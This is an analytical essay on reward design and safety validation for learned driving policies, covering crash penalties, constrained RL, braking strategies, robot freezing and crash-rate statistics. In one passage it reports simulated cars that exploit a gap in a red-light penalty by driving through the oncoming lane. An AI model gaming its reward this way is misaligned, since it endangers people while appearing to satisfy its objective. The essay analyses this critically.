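A policy can be optimal for its reward and still reckless by a public standard, because the reward may penalize crashes far too lightly. Suppose a car trained with C = 100 finds a way to save one second that raises its crash rate by 0.9 percentage points. The change improves its score, so a perfect learner would adopt it, and the car would have one additional crash in every 111 crossings.

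Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can use existing prices. They cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which converts small reductions in the risk of death into dollars and was $11.6 million in 2020. If we assume that an hour is worth $50, a death costs as much as 232,000 lost hours. Saving one second would then justify raising the probability of a death by about one in 835 million.

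*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) defines a simulated truck's reward in euros. A collision costs €1,000 and the driver costs €50 per hour, so a collision costs as much as 20 hours (72,000 seconds) of the driver's time. At the same wage, the 100-second penalty in the intersection experiment equals €1.39.

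By Knox and colleagues' method, the truck's reward function breaks even at about 4,100 km per collision, assuming a truck that declines the trip scores zero. This figure is based on the 3 km route, a revenue of €4.41 and a lowest running cost of €3.68. The reward function would just pass the test that the nine earlier ones failed, but this result depends heavily on what counts as the safe alternative. If the truck instead has to stand still with a paid driver until the 200-second limit, the break-even figure drops to about 855 km per collision and the reward function fails.

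The €1,000 is also the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. It leaves out most of the harm to other people, which a public standard would have to include. Expressing a reward in money makes such omissions easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

Failing to penalise a dangerous manoeuvre can cause as much trouble as penalising it too lightly. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched.

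### Limiting crashes instead of pricing them

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets the highest acceptable crash probability, d, and the learner minimises time among the policies that stay within it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for this limit, that vehicles must not risk collisions just to save travel time.

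A learner can't easily search only among policies that meet the limit, since it doesn't know in advance which ones do. The most common solution is to minimise

T + λ × (p − d)

and keep adjusting λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. It goes up while crashes exceed the limit and comes down, though never below zero, once they are under it. Because λ × d is the same for every policy, the learner ranks policies by T + λ × p. This is the earlier formula with λ in place of C, so the multiplier is a price that the algorithm finds for itself. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes multipliers as working like penalty coefficients.

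Suppose the crash limit is 0.5% and the choice is among the three policies in the table. If λ starts at 10, the fast policy scores best, but it crashes in 5% of trials, so λ rises. Above 25 the middle policy scores best, but its 1% crash rate is still too high, so λ keeps rising. Above 333 the slow policy scores best, and its 0.1% crash rate is under the limit, so λ falls until the middle policy scores best again. The multiplier then moves back and forth around 333, the crash penalty implied by the limit. This value also measures how much time a looser limit would save. If the car could alternate between the middle and slow policies, allowing another 0.1 percentage points of crashes would save about a third of a second per trial.

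A fixed crash penalty and a fixed limit on the crash rate have different effects when conditions change. Suppose traffic gets heavier and avoiding each crash takes more waiting. The car then crashes more often under the penalty, whereas under the limit the crash rate stays the same and trips take longer. Crashes increase under the penalty because the delay needed to avoid some of them now lowers the reward more than the penalty would. A limit therefore protects better against a policy that crashes more often to save time, provided the learned policy meets the limit.

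*CRLLK* (2025) uses this approach to keep a car in its lane. It learns the penalty weights for leaving the lane and for colliding as multipliers, instead of having them set by hand, and reports better results than traditional methods on distance travelled, lane deviations and avoiding collisions. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit for a group of moving agents is zero collisions, but the multiplier has a maximum. Once it reaches that maximum, the agents face an ordinary fixed penalty again, and the reward gained by colliding can exceed it.

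A car can also meet a limit on average risk by driving very safely on empty roads and badly at one intersection. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that lets the multiplier vary with the situation, so the penalty for risk can rise where the car is breaking the limit. It also describes a safety layer, which replaces a risky action with the nearest one that an approximate model rates as safe. With any of these methods, someone still has to decide how many crashes are acceptable.

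### Tracing the frontier

Comparing two policies at a single crash penalty, C, often can't settle whether the faster one is reckless. For example, an old policy might take 6.0 seconds and crash in 1.0% of trials, while a new one takes 5.5 seconds and crashes in 1.4%. The new policy has a lower total of time plus expected crash penalty at C = 100 (6.9 against 7.0), but a higher one at C = 200 (8.3 against 8.0). Retraining the old policy with lower crash penalties until it also takes 5.5 seconds lets us compare crash rates at the same speed. The new policy is better if the retrained one crashes in 1.8% of trials, but worse if it crashes in only 1.2%.

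Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, recommend comparing whole frontiers for this reason. If one method's frontier is better at most or all weightings of crashes against time, that method is better, and nobody has to agree on the right weighting first. They don't give safety unlimited priority because customers will give up only so much time for it, and because a car that drives much more cautiously than people do can itself cause danger.

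A simulated car had to cross from the right lane of a four-lane freeway to the left lane within a set distance. One planner estimated how aggressive or timid each nearby driver was. Compared with simpler planners that treated other drivers' behaviour as either purely random or exactly known, this planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. The simulated drivers always braked in time, so the results include no crashes, and "unsafe" meant that some vehicle had to brake hard.

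Varying C does not find every policy on the frontier. Suppose the middle policy in the table took 7.5 seconds and crashed in 2.5% of trials. It would still be safer than the fast policy and quicker than the slow one, but no value of C would select it. A rule that chose the quickest policy with a crash rate below 3% would select it. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) takes this approach to conflicting driving rules, trying many limits and discarding any solution that another one beats. Varying C alone loses less than this example suggests, because choosing at random between the fast and slow policies could average 7.5 seconds with under 2% crashes, though few passengers would want a car that chose at random how carefully to drive.

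A fair comparison tunes the competing methods as well as the new one. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) varies the weights of two competing overtaking methods before comparing them with its own. Those methods could match the new one on either the smallest time gap or the smallest distance to the other vehicle, but often did worse on the other measure. Both measure safety, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the safer overtaking added.

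Training a separate policy for every crash price takes a lot of computation. Policies that take the price as an input, like those of Sisask and colleagues, avoid most of it. Pathare and colleagues trained their truck-driving policy in a similar way and tested it with 500 different weightings of safety, energy and driver time. Doubling the weight on driver time relative to safety halves the effective price of a collision, from 72,000 seconds to 36,000.

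The frontier that Pathare and colleagues published can't show whether the faster policies crash more, because it plots driver cost against energy cost and includes only policies without a collision. They left the others out because an early crash ends the trip and makes it look cheap. They also tested each policy in only five episodes, and a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five without a collision.

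## How driving fast, slowing and braking change time and risk

A reward function sets the value of a second and of a crash, but a policy's score depends on its individual decisions to drive fast, slow or brake. Driving fast saves time but increases the car's stopping distance. Slowing and braking make the trip longer, and how much safety they add depends largely on their timing.

### Speed and stopping distance

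A car that stops for an obstacle first travels some distance before its brakes act, and then some more while it slows down. For a speed v, a reaction time t and steady braking at a rate a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car takes 1 second to react and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s². At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) it covers 11.1 m before braking and 10.3 m while braking, or 21.4 m in all. At 50 km/h it needs 30.0 m to stop. If cars at both speeds begin to react 21.4 m from an obstacle, the slower one stops just short of it, while the faster one has only 7.5 m left for braking and hits it at about 36 km/h.

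Over 100 m of clear road, the extra 10 km/h saves 1.8 seconds. The car saves that time on every trip, but the extra speed does harm only when something blocks the road too close for the car to stop in time. A handful of trials may not include such a case, so the higher speed can appear to add no risk.

Reacting sooner can offset the higher speed. The car at 50 km/h would also stop within 21.4 m if it began braking after 0.4 seconds instead of 1 second, so a policy that detects a conflict 0.6 seconds earlier can drive 10 km/h faster and stop in the same distance. At 60 km/h a faster reaction is not enough, because braking alone takes 23.1 m. The policy would have to predict the conflict and start braking more than 21.4 m away.

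### Slowing early or braking late

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. A car crosses the same intersection many times, and in 30% of trials another road user gets in its way. One strategy is to slow down on every approach, which adds 2 seconds per trial and leaves a crash probability of 2%. The other is to drive fast and brake only when a conflict appears. Braking adds 4 seconds in the 30% of trials with a conflict, so the average delay is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 seconds. The crash probability is 0.3 times the share of conflicts in which braking fails to prevent a crash.

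| Strategy | Trials with late braking | Average delay | Crash probability | Delay plus crash penalty at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow early | 0% | 2.0 s | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Brake late, fails in 5% of conflicts | 30% | 1.2 s | 1.5% | 2.7 |
| Brake late, fails in 10% of conflicts | 30% | 1.2 s | 3.0% | 4.2 |

If braking fails in 5% of conflicts, the second strategy is faster and safer than slowing early. If braking fails in 10%, the second strategy is still faster but riskier. The two strategies have the same crash probability when braking fails in 6.7% of conflicts, or one in fifteen.

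The two late-braking cars have the same action mix and almost the same average time. Counting their actions shows how they gained time, but not whether they gained it safely. The music-aware policy's shift from SLOW to FAST and BRAKE in the intersection experiment would fit either car.

Slowing early only narrowly beats the riskier version of late braking at that experiment's crash penalty of 100 seconds, and it loses if the penalty is below 80 seconds.

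Late braking saves time only if conflicts occur in fewer than half of the trials. If they occurred in 60%, the average delay would rise to 2.4 seconds, longer than the delay from slowing every time, and the crash probability would be 3% even with the more reliable braking. Slowing early would presumably become riskier too. The model also assumes that driving fast doesn't cause conflicts, although a car that arrives quickly gives other people less time to notice it.

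### Timing, force and margin

The two late-braking cars differ in how they brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within 40 m by braking at 2.4 m/s². If it starts braking 20 m away, it needs 4.8 m/s², and at 15 m it needs 6.4 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² assumed above. An action count records one BRAKE in each case. For the same conflicts, a policy that has become better at predicting them should brake earlier and less hard, while one that has merely become bolder should brake later and harder.

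*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) compared three policies with almost the same three actions as Liebman and Stone's car. A simulated car had to cross an intersection where an obstacle hid part of the traffic. Twice a second, it chose to drive fast (5 m/s), drive slowly (1 m/s) or brake as hard as possible. One learned policy received +1 for crossing, −2 for a collision and a tiny penalty for each time step. Another received a score at every step, weighted 80% on risk and 20% on speed. The third was a hand-written rule that took the fastest action it could show to be safe in the worst case.

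The risk score depended on two conditions, which describe the car's margin without waiting for a crash:

- *Safe stop*: the car can still stop before the area where its path crosses the other vehicle's.
- *Safe leave*: the car can clear that area before the other vehicle arrives, even if the other vehicle accelerates as hard as it can.

Only one of the two conditions has to hold for each vehicle. When neither holds, the car is relying on the other driver to prevent a crash. For the second condition, a gap of 3 seconds or more carried no penalty, and a gap under 0.1 seconds carried the full penalty of 1. Between those limits, the penalty grew with the square of the shortfall, so the penalty for a gap of 1.5 seconds was about 0.27. The car's score depended on whichever vehicle left it the least margin.

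All three policies drove fast about equally often. The policy trained only on collisions drove slowly least often and stopped most often, while the policy trained on risk drove slowly most often and stopped least often. Kamran and colleagues describe the collision-trained policy as driving fast into situations with poor visibility, then stopping suddenly when a collision was close. In most tests with dense traffic, severe obstruction, noisy sensors or a short sensor range, the policy trained on risk succeeded more often.

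This is a reason for caution about the action mix in Liebman and Stone's experiment, because the less reliable policy here slowed less and stopped more. But a high stop count may partly reflect long waits instead of sudden braking, since at two decisions per second, a car that waits 4 seconds at a stop line adds eight stops to the total. The success rates also count both collisions and unfinished trips as failures. Recording the distance and speed at which each stop began would have tested the sudden-braking explanation directly.

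A small collision penalty probably doesn't explain why the collision-only policy drove so boldly. The penalty for a collision equaled the penalty for 200,000 time steps, or about 28 hours of driving. However, the learner discounted future rewards by 1% per decision, so each second of delay reduced the value of a successful crossing by about 2%. By that rough calculation, crashing instead of crossing was as bad as about 150 seconds of delay, still more than in the intersection experiment. The larger difference is that this policy received no penalty for narrow escapes, so it had to learn about danger from collisions alone.

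In Liebman and Stone's simulation, the distance between the two cars when BRAKE began and the time by which they missed each other would have been more useful measures of risk than braking force. Braking force would have been of little use because BRAKE always meant a complete stop.

### Slowing to keep options open

A slower car can wait longer before deciding whether to stop, because it needs less distance to do so. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 1 m/s stops in about 1.1 m, while one moving at 5 m/s needs about 7.1 m. The slower car can move forward to see around an obstruction and still have room to stop. The faster car has to decide earlier, with less information about what is behind the obstruction.

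*Risk Assessment and Planning with Bidirectional Reachability for Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2019) presents a planner that uses this option at blind intersections. The planner works out where its own car could be over the next few moments, then calculates backwards to find where another vehicle would have to be now to hit it. An action is safe if the sensors show that those places are empty. If a building hides them, the action carries risk, but moving forward slightly may bring them into view.

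In one simulated crossing with a car approaching from the left, an earlier planner braked twice. Yu's planner braked once, less hard, and then crept forward for 1.6 seconds until it could see enough to go. It never stopped completely, and its speed at the end of the simulation was 57.9% higher than the earlier planner's. Slowing saved time because the car did not have to accelerate from a standstill.

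Yu and colleagues compared crashes separately, using a thousand random scenarios at each of 74 intersections. The median collision rate was 0.20%, compared with 1.70% for an older planner of their own. The speed comparison used a different rival planner, so the two results don't show that creeping forward beat any single rival on both time and crashes. The other cars drove at constant speed without reacting, so the rates include crashes that real drivers might have prevented.

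### Slowing as a signal

Slowing also helps other people predict what the car will do next. A pedestrian who understands that a car is yielding can cross at once, so the car can continue sooner. If it is unclear whether the car is yielding, both may wait.

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, worked out what makes slowing clear. Their model uses the *time gap*, the car's distance d from the crossing point divided by its speed v. If the car brakes at a rate b, the time gap changes by

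b × d / v² − 1 seconds per second

At constant speed, b is zero and the gap shrinks by one second every second. A car that brakes steadily to stop exactly at the crossing point has b = v² / (2d), so its gap still shrinks by half a second every second until it stops. The car is yielding, but for most of the approach a pedestrian sees the available time shrink. The gap widens only if b is greater than v² / d, which is twice the braking needed to stop at the crossing.

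For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the time gap to a pedestrian 40 m away starts to widen when the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the pedestrian is 80 m away, 1.25 m/s² is enough, so a car that slows early can give a clear signal with gentle braking. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, summarises experiments consistent with this. Pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly, whereas harsh braking made them keep away.

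The pedestrian in the model decides once a second whether to cross, with a probability that depends on the time gap and how it is changing. At a gap of 4 seconds, the published formula gives a probability of about 17% if the car holds its speed, 20% if it is braking to stop exactly at the crossing, and 33% if the gap is widening by half a second per second. These chances accumulate with each decision, so a signal also has to last long enough for the pedestrian to respond to it.

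Amann and colleagues then had a planner choose how a car travelling at 10 m/s should approach a pedestrian, weighing the car's comfort and progress against the pedestrian's waiting time. With the pedestrian 30 m away, the car kept its speed. The worst of the options shown was to brake hard for a moment, which made the ride less comfortable and lost time but barely changed the chance that the pedestrian would cross. At 40 m, the car slowed noticeably, widening the gap to let the pedestrian cross. At 90 m, the gap was already so large that the car didn't need to signal to the pedestrian. The distance at which yielding becomes worthwhile depends on the weights the researchers chose, and they had not yet tested the model with real pedestrians.

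Slowing can also signal the opposite. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) simulated a car merging into a roundabout while another approached. They compared an egoistic policy, based only on the car's own driving, with a "courtesy" policy and a "confidence" policy. The courtesy policy was designed to disturb the other car's plans as little as possible, and the confidence policy to make the other car's behaviour predictable.

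Slowing down could either yield to the other car or block it, depending on the merging car's position. When the merging car was behind or level, the courteous policy braked to let the other car through. When the merging car was ahead, the courteous policy sped up to leave more room, while the confidence policy slowed down and blocked the other car.

| Policy of the merging car | Average distance between the cars | Average interaction time |
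|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courteous | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Confidence | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

The courteous policy left the most room and had the shortest interactions, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that cooperation makes driving more efficient. But they timed each interaction only until either car passed the point where the two paths met. A courteous car that waits can therefore produce a short interaction and still get through later than an egoistic one. The other car also knew the merging car's actions exactly, which ruled out misread signals. The figures support the claim that cooperation helps the pair of cars, but they don't include the merging car's completion time.

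### The freezing robot problem

A policy that moves only when it can find a safe path may not move at all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes a detour even though people would have let it through.

Poor prediction is one cause. If a robot is unsure where each person will be in a few seconds, it has to keep clear of a wide area around every one of them, and these areas soon cover the whole floor. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, argues that a robot can freeze even if it predicts everyone's path perfectly. His argument runs as follows:

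1. The planner looks for the path with the lowest cost, counting its length and a penalty for colliding with anyone.
2. It treats the other people's paths as fixed, whatever the robot does.
3. Each additional person takes up some of the floor and never frees any, so the lowest available cost rises as the crowd grows.
4. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty about people's paths only makes this happen sooner.

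The second step is the weak one, because people adjust. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder usually move apart for someone coming the other way, but on this reasoning they would block the corridor completely. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that a robot in a dense crowd needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid each other.

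Trautman's solution predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by

1 − α × exp(−d² / (2h²))

for each pair and each moment, where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far their influence reaches and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations in which people and robot bend their paths around each other thus become the most probable ones, and the robot follows its own part of the best combination. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

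Trautman tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with a robot that had to travel 6 m at no more than 0.3 m/s. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19% of 108. But the cooperative planner had faced thinner crowds. If its failure rate at each crowd density is applied to the densities the other planner faced, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still about half the other planner's rate, but the estimate relies on only two or three runs at the highest densities.

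Too much caution was also dangerous. The planner that ignored cooperation often found no way through the middle of the room, so it crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them. Its completed runs still had respectable times because it finished mainly when the crowd had already left an opening.

A third planner moved straight ahead at the highest speed it considered safe, and stopped if it considered no speed safe. In dense crowds it barely moved until people had left, and it completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman also found that people had trouble telling whether a motionless robot was waiting for them or switched off. The cooperative robot's intentions were easier to read because it kept turning to look for a way through.

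Another remedy is to keep the robot out of places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will close in on the robot and steers it around that zone. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios.

Cars can get stuck because they can't see far enough, as well as because they lack space. When Kamran and colleagues reduced the sensor range to 40 m, the car using their hand-written rule could not establish that any movement was safe, so it failed to cross. The policy trained on risk still crossed, because it could weigh a small risk against progress. Yu and colleagues likewise note that the safest action is often to stop and never reach the goal. Their planner therefore gives progress a weight so small that it matters only when all the available actions are almost free of risk.

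Getting a policy that has frozen in place to move again can mean removing needless caution or accepting more crashes, and the choice is harder for a car than for a cafeteria robot. Trautman's robot assumes at first that people will make room and drops that assumption if they don't. It moves at 0.3 m/s and needs about half a second to stop, so it can stop within 15 cm, whereas a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 30 m.

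## What a non-significant crash difference can show

Liebman and Stone found no significant difference in crash rates between their two learned policies. The differences this result can rule out depend on the number of crashes, which they do not state. The calculations below assume that the music-unaware policy crashed in about 10% of its 1,056 trials (22 participants with 48 trials each), but the true rate may be higher or lower.

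### A p-value and a confidence interval for the music experiment

Suppose the music-unaware policy crashed 106 times (a rate of 10.0%) and the music-aware policy 95 times (9.0%), which would match the slight trend that Liebman and Stone describe. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two policies really crash equally often. Here it is 0.41. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 106 crashes for the music-unaware policy, the music-aware policy's crash rate would be significantly higher only if it crashed at least 135 times.

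A p-value of 0.41 does not mean that the policies have a 41% chance of being equally safe. It means that equal crash rates would often produce counts like these, and slightly unequal crash rates would often produce them too. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of differences that fit the data. For crash rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n trials, the 95% interval is roughly

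(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

If both crash rates are 10%, the interval for the difference is 2.6 percentage points either side of zero. With 106 and 95 crashes, it runs from 3.5 points lower to 1.5 points higher for the music-aware policy. So the music-aware policy's true crash rate could be higher even if it crashed less often in the experiment.

The experiment counts each percentage point added to the crash rate as one second lost per trial. The music-aware policy could therefore have saved a second per trial, lost all of that benefit through additional crashes, and still passed the crash check.

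The problem remains at other crash rates, although the width of the interval changes. At a 20% crash rate, the interval is ±3.4 points. At 2%, it narrows to ±1.2 points, but that is still more than half the crash rate itself. With the 528 trials per policy under sad music, the interval at a 10% crash rate is ±3.6 points.

### The chance of missing a real increase

Statistical power is the probability that the experiment would detect an increase in crash rate of a given size. The table assumes that the music-unaware policy's true crash rate is 10%.

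| True crash rate of the music-aware policy | Additional crashes expected in 1,056 trials | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11 | 12% |
| 12% | 21 | 31% |
| 13% | 32 | 58% |
| 14% | 42 | 81% |
| 15% | 53 | 94% |

This experiment reaches 80% power, a common target, only if the crash rate rises from 10% to about 14%. Detecting a rise to 11% with the same power would take about 14,700 trials per policy, or about 300 participants.

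An experiment this size would show no significant difference 88% of the time if the music-aware policy really crashed in 11% of trials, and 95% of the time if the policies were equally safe. A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence that the policies are equally safe.

Liebman and Stone's figure of 19 or 20 participants came from the effect size of 0.13 for completion times, not from crash rates. If 0.13 is the difference in mean time divided by the standard deviation of the times, the usual formula for 80% power is

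n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.13² ≈ 929 trials per policy

At 48 trials per participant, that is 19.4 participants. The close match suggests that they read the effect size this way and counted every trial as independent. But this reading does not fit their completion-time results. An effect of 0.13 over 1,056 trials per policy would give a p-value of about 0.003, and they report p-values far below 0.001.

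A rise in the crash rate from 10% to 11% has an effect size of only 0.03 by the same measure. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many trials.

An experiment can easily be large enough to show that a policy is faster but far too small to show whether the time saved outweighs any added crashes. If completion times had a standard deviation of 2 seconds, which is a guess, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations would save 0.26 seconds. If each crash counts as 100 lost seconds, a rise of 0.26 percentage points in the crash rate would cancel that saving. Detecting a rise that small would take more than 200,000 trials per policy.

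### Trials that are not independent

The interval of ±2.6 points assumes 1,056 independent trials per policy, but the trials came from only 22 people, each facing a different pair of networks. Some people probably crash more than others, although those differences largely cancel out because everyone drove against both policies. The gap between the two policies may still vary from person to person.

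If τ is the standard deviation of that gap and k the number of participants, the interval becomes

(p₂ − p₁) ± 2.08 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n + τ² / k)

The multiplier is 2.08 instead of 1.96 because 22 participants give only a rough estimate of τ. With τ at 5 percentage points, the interval widens from ±2.6 to ±3.5 points. Giving each participant more trials reduces only the first term under the root. Even with unlimited trials per participant, the interval would be ±2.2 points, so narrowing it further would require more participants.

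Simulation studies have a similar problem with training runs. Two networks trained by the same method can end up with different crash rates, because each starts from different random values and trains on different experience. Researchers can test one trained network in a million episodes and learn its crash rate almost exactly, but they still know little about how often other networks trained by that method would crash. If crash rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and researchers train three networks with each of two methods, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods is about ±6.8 points, however many test episodes they run.

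The variation among Liebman and Stone's 22 pairs of networks matters because their claim is about the value of the music signal. A company putting one particular network on the road would instead need that network's crash rate.

Dependence between trials can also make a difference easier to detect. In a simulator, both policies can face the same trials, and then only the trials with different outcomes count in the comparison. Suppose that, in 1,056 shared trials, both policies crash in 90, only the old one crashes in 16, and only the new one crashes in 5. The totals are again 106 and 95, but the p-value falls from 0.41 to about 0.03.

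### Testing that a policy is no worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two crash rates are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small experiment rarely provides enough evidence to do so, which favours anyone hoping to find no difference. In *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways*, a talk to road-safety researchers, Harshman (2004) proposed holding claims of "no difference" to the same standard of proof as claims of a difference. To claim no difference, a researcher would first choose the largest increase in accidents that would be trivial, then show that the data contradict the assumption that the true increase is larger. Harshman pointed out that American drug regulators already require such proof for generic medicines.

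When only an increase matters, this is a *non-inferiority test*. With a margin of one percentage point, it would work as follows for the two driving policies:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers fix the margin at one point and the risk of wrongly passing a policy at 5%.
2. They calculate how many trials they need for 80% power if both policies really crash 10% of the time: n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01², or about 11,100 per policy.
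3. They run the trials and calculate the upper limit for the increase, which is the observed difference plus 1.645 times its standard error (the square root in the first interval formula).
4. The new policy passes if this upper limit is below one point.

If the old policy crashed 1,110 times and the new one 1,130 times, the observed increase would be 0.18 points and the upper limit would be 0.85 points, so the new policy would pass. With 1,150 crashes, the upper limit would be 1.03 points and the new policy would fail, even though the difference between 1,110 and 1,150 would not be significant in the ordinary test.

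The music experiment was about a tenth of the required size. With 1,056 trials per policy, a non-inferiority test has 80% power only if the margin is at least about 3.2 points, which allows for a rise in the crash rate from 10% to 13.2%. A safer policy needs fewer trials to pass. If the new policy's true crash rate were 9%, about 2,700 trials per policy would be enough for a one-point margin.

### Who sets the margin

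No formula determines the margin, but one option is to derive it from the exchange rate between crashes and time. If a policy saves half a second per trial and a crash counts as 100 seconds, an increase of half a percentage point in the crash rate cancels the benefit. Testing against that margin takes about 44,500 trials per policy. However, the margin then depends on the crash penalty that the designer chose for training, which may be far too low.

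ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when a vehicle's systems work as designed, allows several safety principles. Those listed by Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* include preventing more harm than the system causes (a positive risk balance), being at least as good as comparable existing systems, and reducing risk as far as is reasonably possible.

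In her testimony to a US congressional committee, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) said there was no consensus on how safe automated vehicles should be. She thought it sensible to allow them on the road once they were judged safer than the average human driver. She added that some policymakers might accept a lower standard at first if early use improved the vehicles quickly, and that a small trial in a controlled setting might justify a lower threshold than general sale. She concluded that setting thresholds takes both objective evidence and "subjective values".

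The margin should at least suit the baseline crash rate. A margin of one percentage point lets a 10% crash rate rise by a tenth, but it lets a 1% crash rate double. Each software update also has to be compared with the original version. If each update may instead be one point worse than the previous one, ten updates can raise the crash rate from 10% to 20% while passing every test.

### When there are no crashes at all

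A record without crashes also has a confidence interval. If a policy's true crash rate is p, the probability of n trials without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It applies when n is reasonably large, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. No crashes in 1,056 trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below 0.28%. The threshold rule that Bouton and colleagues tested on left turns had no crashes in a thousand runs, so its true crash rate could be as high as 0.3%, above the 0.2% they observed for their planner.

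Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to miles on public roads. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

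Estimating a death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, because 1.96 / √96 is 0.2. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Setting a limit takes less driving when events are more frequent. By the rule of three, it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury (77 reported per 100 million miles) or 1.6 million without a reported crash (190 per 100 million).

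*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the RAND Corporation's estimate that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles. It objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is fair for a handful of deaths, but a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 over 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30. A larger weakness of the estimate is its low statistical power, since a fleet that really is 20% safer would have only about an even chance of proving it over that distance. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 11 billion miles.

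Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before vehicles went on sale. That conclusion depends on fleet size as well as statistics. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but a fleet that large would hardly be a test fleet.

ISO 21448 contains the rule of three in another form. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the standard's example for automatic emergency braking sets the test distance at

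distance = −ln(α) / accepted rate

where α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is not good enough. At α = 5% this is 3 divided by the accepted rate. In the example, the hazard is braking for no reason, and the accepted rate comes from how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If the system brakes wrongly even once before reaching the distance, it fails. The engineers may have to modify it, and they must start a new test. They can't simply extend the old one, because repeated extensions would raise the chance of passing a bad system above α.

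Systems that are safer than the accepted rate can often fail this test too. A system with half the accepted rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74%. Engineers can decide in advance to tolerate one event, which raises the required distance from 3.0 divided by the accepted rate to 4.7 divided by that rate. The calculation assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the test routes cover the situations the vehicle will meet in use.

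### Right turn on red

Road-safety researchers have already argued over a time-saving rule that seemed harmless in small studies. Most of the United States lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping and giving way, which saves waiting time and fuel. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, a 1975 federal law led the remaining states to adopt the rule. Compton and Milton (1994) describe the early evidence in *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red*, a report to Congress. A 1976 federal study found substantial economic benefits with "an insignificant or no increase in crashes". Another study that year compared 20 Virginia intersections before and after the change and found a small increase in crashes that was not statistically significant.

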